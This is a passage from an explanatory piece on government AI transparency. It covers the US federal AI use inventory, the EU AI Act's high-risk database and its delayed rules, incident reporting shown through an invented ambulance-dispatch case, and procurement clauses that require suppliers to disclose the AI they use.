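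The federal inventory helps outsiders check these decisions by requiring agencies to list uses that OMB's rules presume to be high-impact but that the agency has decided are not. It lists 110 such uses, and a journalist can ask about each one. Inspectors general can look further. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported that the Small Business Administration's inspector general called in September for better classification of the agency's high-impact uses. Such audits cover one agency at a time, usually long after it has filed its inventory.

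Fewer than half of the inventory's entries identify the system's developer. Where agencies did provide this information, contractors had worked on 72 percent of the deployed uses. The Department of Justice acknowledges that it has withheld some information because of legal restrictions on sharing, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. The inventory lists the FBI's use of facial recognition but does not show defendants whether it was used in their cases.

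### The EU's postponed database

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that ranks job applicants, judges creditworthiness or helps decide who receives public benefits. Suppliers must register such systems in an EU database before selling them, giving each system's name, purpose and basic logic, and the countries where it is available. Public bodies must also register that they use a system. Systems for critical infrastructure are registered nationally instead. Police, migration and border authorities use a section of the database that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read.

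A private company that uses somebody else's system doesn't have to register. A rejected job applicant could look up what a screening product does, but not which employers use it. Regulators would therefore have a good list of products but an incomplete record of who uses them. The database is still the only one of the three registers that covers AI sold to banks and employers.

The Act also lets suppliers classify their own systems. A supplier can treat a listed system as not high-risk if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, doesn't materially influence the decision, and doesn't profile people. As adopted in 2024, the Act required suppliers to register these exempted systems too, which would let outsiders challenge a doubtful exemption, much as the American list of 110 does.

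In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement for exempted systems and postponing the rules for high-risk systems, as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital rules. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to keep the requirement but accepted the delay. The main rules for hiring, credit and similar uses move from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as lifts move from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

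The delay could also let more systems avoid registration. The Act mostly exempts systems that are already on the market when the rules begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. Public authorities' systems have to comply eventually, but an employer that buys screening software in 2027 might use it for years without the product ever appearing in the database.

### A late ambulance

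The Act also requires suppliers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. This duty is separate from the ones on developers of the largest general-purpose models. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

In an invented case set in early 2028, a public ambulance service uses software to rank emergency calls, a use the Act treats as high-risk. The software gives a low rank to a man who is having a stroke. The ambulance arrives after 70 minutes, and he dies. The service's contract for the software forbids it to discuss the software's performance with third parties.

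| Step | What the Act requires | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The ambulance service notices | Staff must monitor the system as its instructions describe | The dispatcher blames a busy night, or doesn't know that AI ranked the call |
| It reports the death | It must immediately inform the supplier, and also the national authority | A manager reads the contract and tells only the supplier |
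| The supplier reports | It must tell the authority as soon as it suspects a link, and within 10 days for a death | It decides that the dispatcher caused the delay |
| The authority acts | It must take appropriate measures within seven days | It lacks the staff or expertise to question the supplier's account |
| Others learn of it | The Act doesn't require the authority to publish the report | The authority treats the details as confidential business information |

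The duty to report overrides the clause, but a manager who doesn't know that may leave reporting to the supplier. The supplier has most of the technical evidence and the most to lose from a report. Until it has informed the authority, the law forbids it to alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause.

Ignorance seems the more likely obstacle. A late ambulance looks like an ordinary failure, and someone would have to compare the software's ranking with the recording of the call to see the error. The Act requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. In an emergency that probably means a notice on a website, which the man's family may never read. If they did suspect the software, they could complain to the authority themselves.

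Other public ambulance services that use the same software should have registered it, so the authority could then use the register to find and warn them within a day. For a product used by private companies, only the supplier would have a list of customers.

### What a government can demand as a buyer

An agency can only register AI that it knows about, and it may not know that its contractor uses AI. It can settle disclosure terms before it signs a contract, when the supplier still wants the sale. The British policy asks public bodies to make clear in the invitation to tender that they will publish a record of the tool, so a company that can't accept this can choose not to bid.

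The White House's memorandum M-25-22, from April 2025, governs how US agencies buy AI. It lets each agency decide when a contract should require the contractor to disclose AI it uses in its own work. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) promotes the new approach partly as a way to remove burdensome reporting by agencies, although OMB's companion memorandum keeps the annual AI inventory.

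The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that the whole federal government can use, went further in March 2026 with a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026), by Fox Rothschild, a law firm that advises contractors, summarizes one of the clause's six main duties as "Disclose AI systems used in performance."

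GSA's clause would not cover the contracts under which Medicare pays private insurers. If those contracts had contained the same term, UnitedHealth would have had to identify nH Predict to the government, perhaps years before the Lokken family sued. That disclosure would have gone only to Medicare, and it would not have included how often the predictions were wrong. For patients to see the disclosure, the contract would need to state that the government will publish it, which would also prevent a confidentiality claim under FOIA.

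The draft's scope was somewhat unclear. Officials were to insert the clause in contracts "for Artificial Intelligence capabilities", which might exclude a contract for a service such as claims processing. *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026), from another law firm, Jenner & Block, reads the proposal as also covering AI that a contractor uses to do its work, the kind of use an agency is most likely to miss.

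In June GSA replaced the draft with one about protecting government data in large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The new version was still a proposal on July 20, when *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) described it for contractors. A clause limited to language models would probably not require a supplier to disclose a statistical risk score, a face-matching program or most of the systems in California's inventory.

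Smaller governments can borrow terms that others have drafted. The city of San José started the GovAI Coalition, a network of American public agencies. The coalition publishes the AI FactSheet, a form on which suppliers describe what their system does, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. A small town has little influence over a large software company, but the company may find it easier to complete one form that many customers use than to negotiate with each one separately. A city that keeps these forms also has much of the material for a register.

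The EU's model contract clauses for buying AI, updated in March 2025, serve a similar purpose for European public bodies. They come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest, and include terms on documentation, audits and registers. The clauses are voluntary, but public bodies can use them now, so a city doesn't have to wait until December 2027 to get this information.

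### Suppliers' objections

The Coalition for Government Procurement's *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) responded to GSA's March draft on behalf of companies that make a significant share of sales under GSA's contracts. The companies' objections carry some weight because agencies can't easily replace so many suppliers at once. The usual arguments against disclosure terms concern cost, security and trade secrets.

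Cost is the strongest argument against a disclosure term that covers every AI system. Email programs, phones and video calls now contain AI, and a contractor with thousands of employees could spend months listing it all. The US government has accepted this argument for its own reporting. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) calls it "impracticable" to report each use of ordinary commercial products separately, and lets agencies report them in bulk. A disclosure term could avoid most of the cost by covering only AI that influences decisions about people or interacts with the public, as the British standard does, because suppliers should already know whether they use such systems.

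Security can justify withholding which signs a fraud program looks for or how a network detects intruders, but it rarely justifies hiding that the program exists. People committing benefit fraud in California, for example, presumably assumed that the state was checking for it.

Trade secrets are a reasonable concern when a form includes questions about a model's design. Under the British standard, departments can describe technical features in general terms, and they mainly report what a tool is for and what they did to make sure it was suitable. Suppliers often publish this much detail in their marketing. A company may still want to hide its government customers from rivals, but the public has a stronger claim to know whom its government pays.

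Purchase terms also work only if the buyer wants openness. The New York police set up their secret fund because they wanted the purchases hidden, so they would not have used a model clause. Contract terms also cannot cover a tool that a government uses without buying it, as New Orleans police did when they texted photos to Project NOLA.
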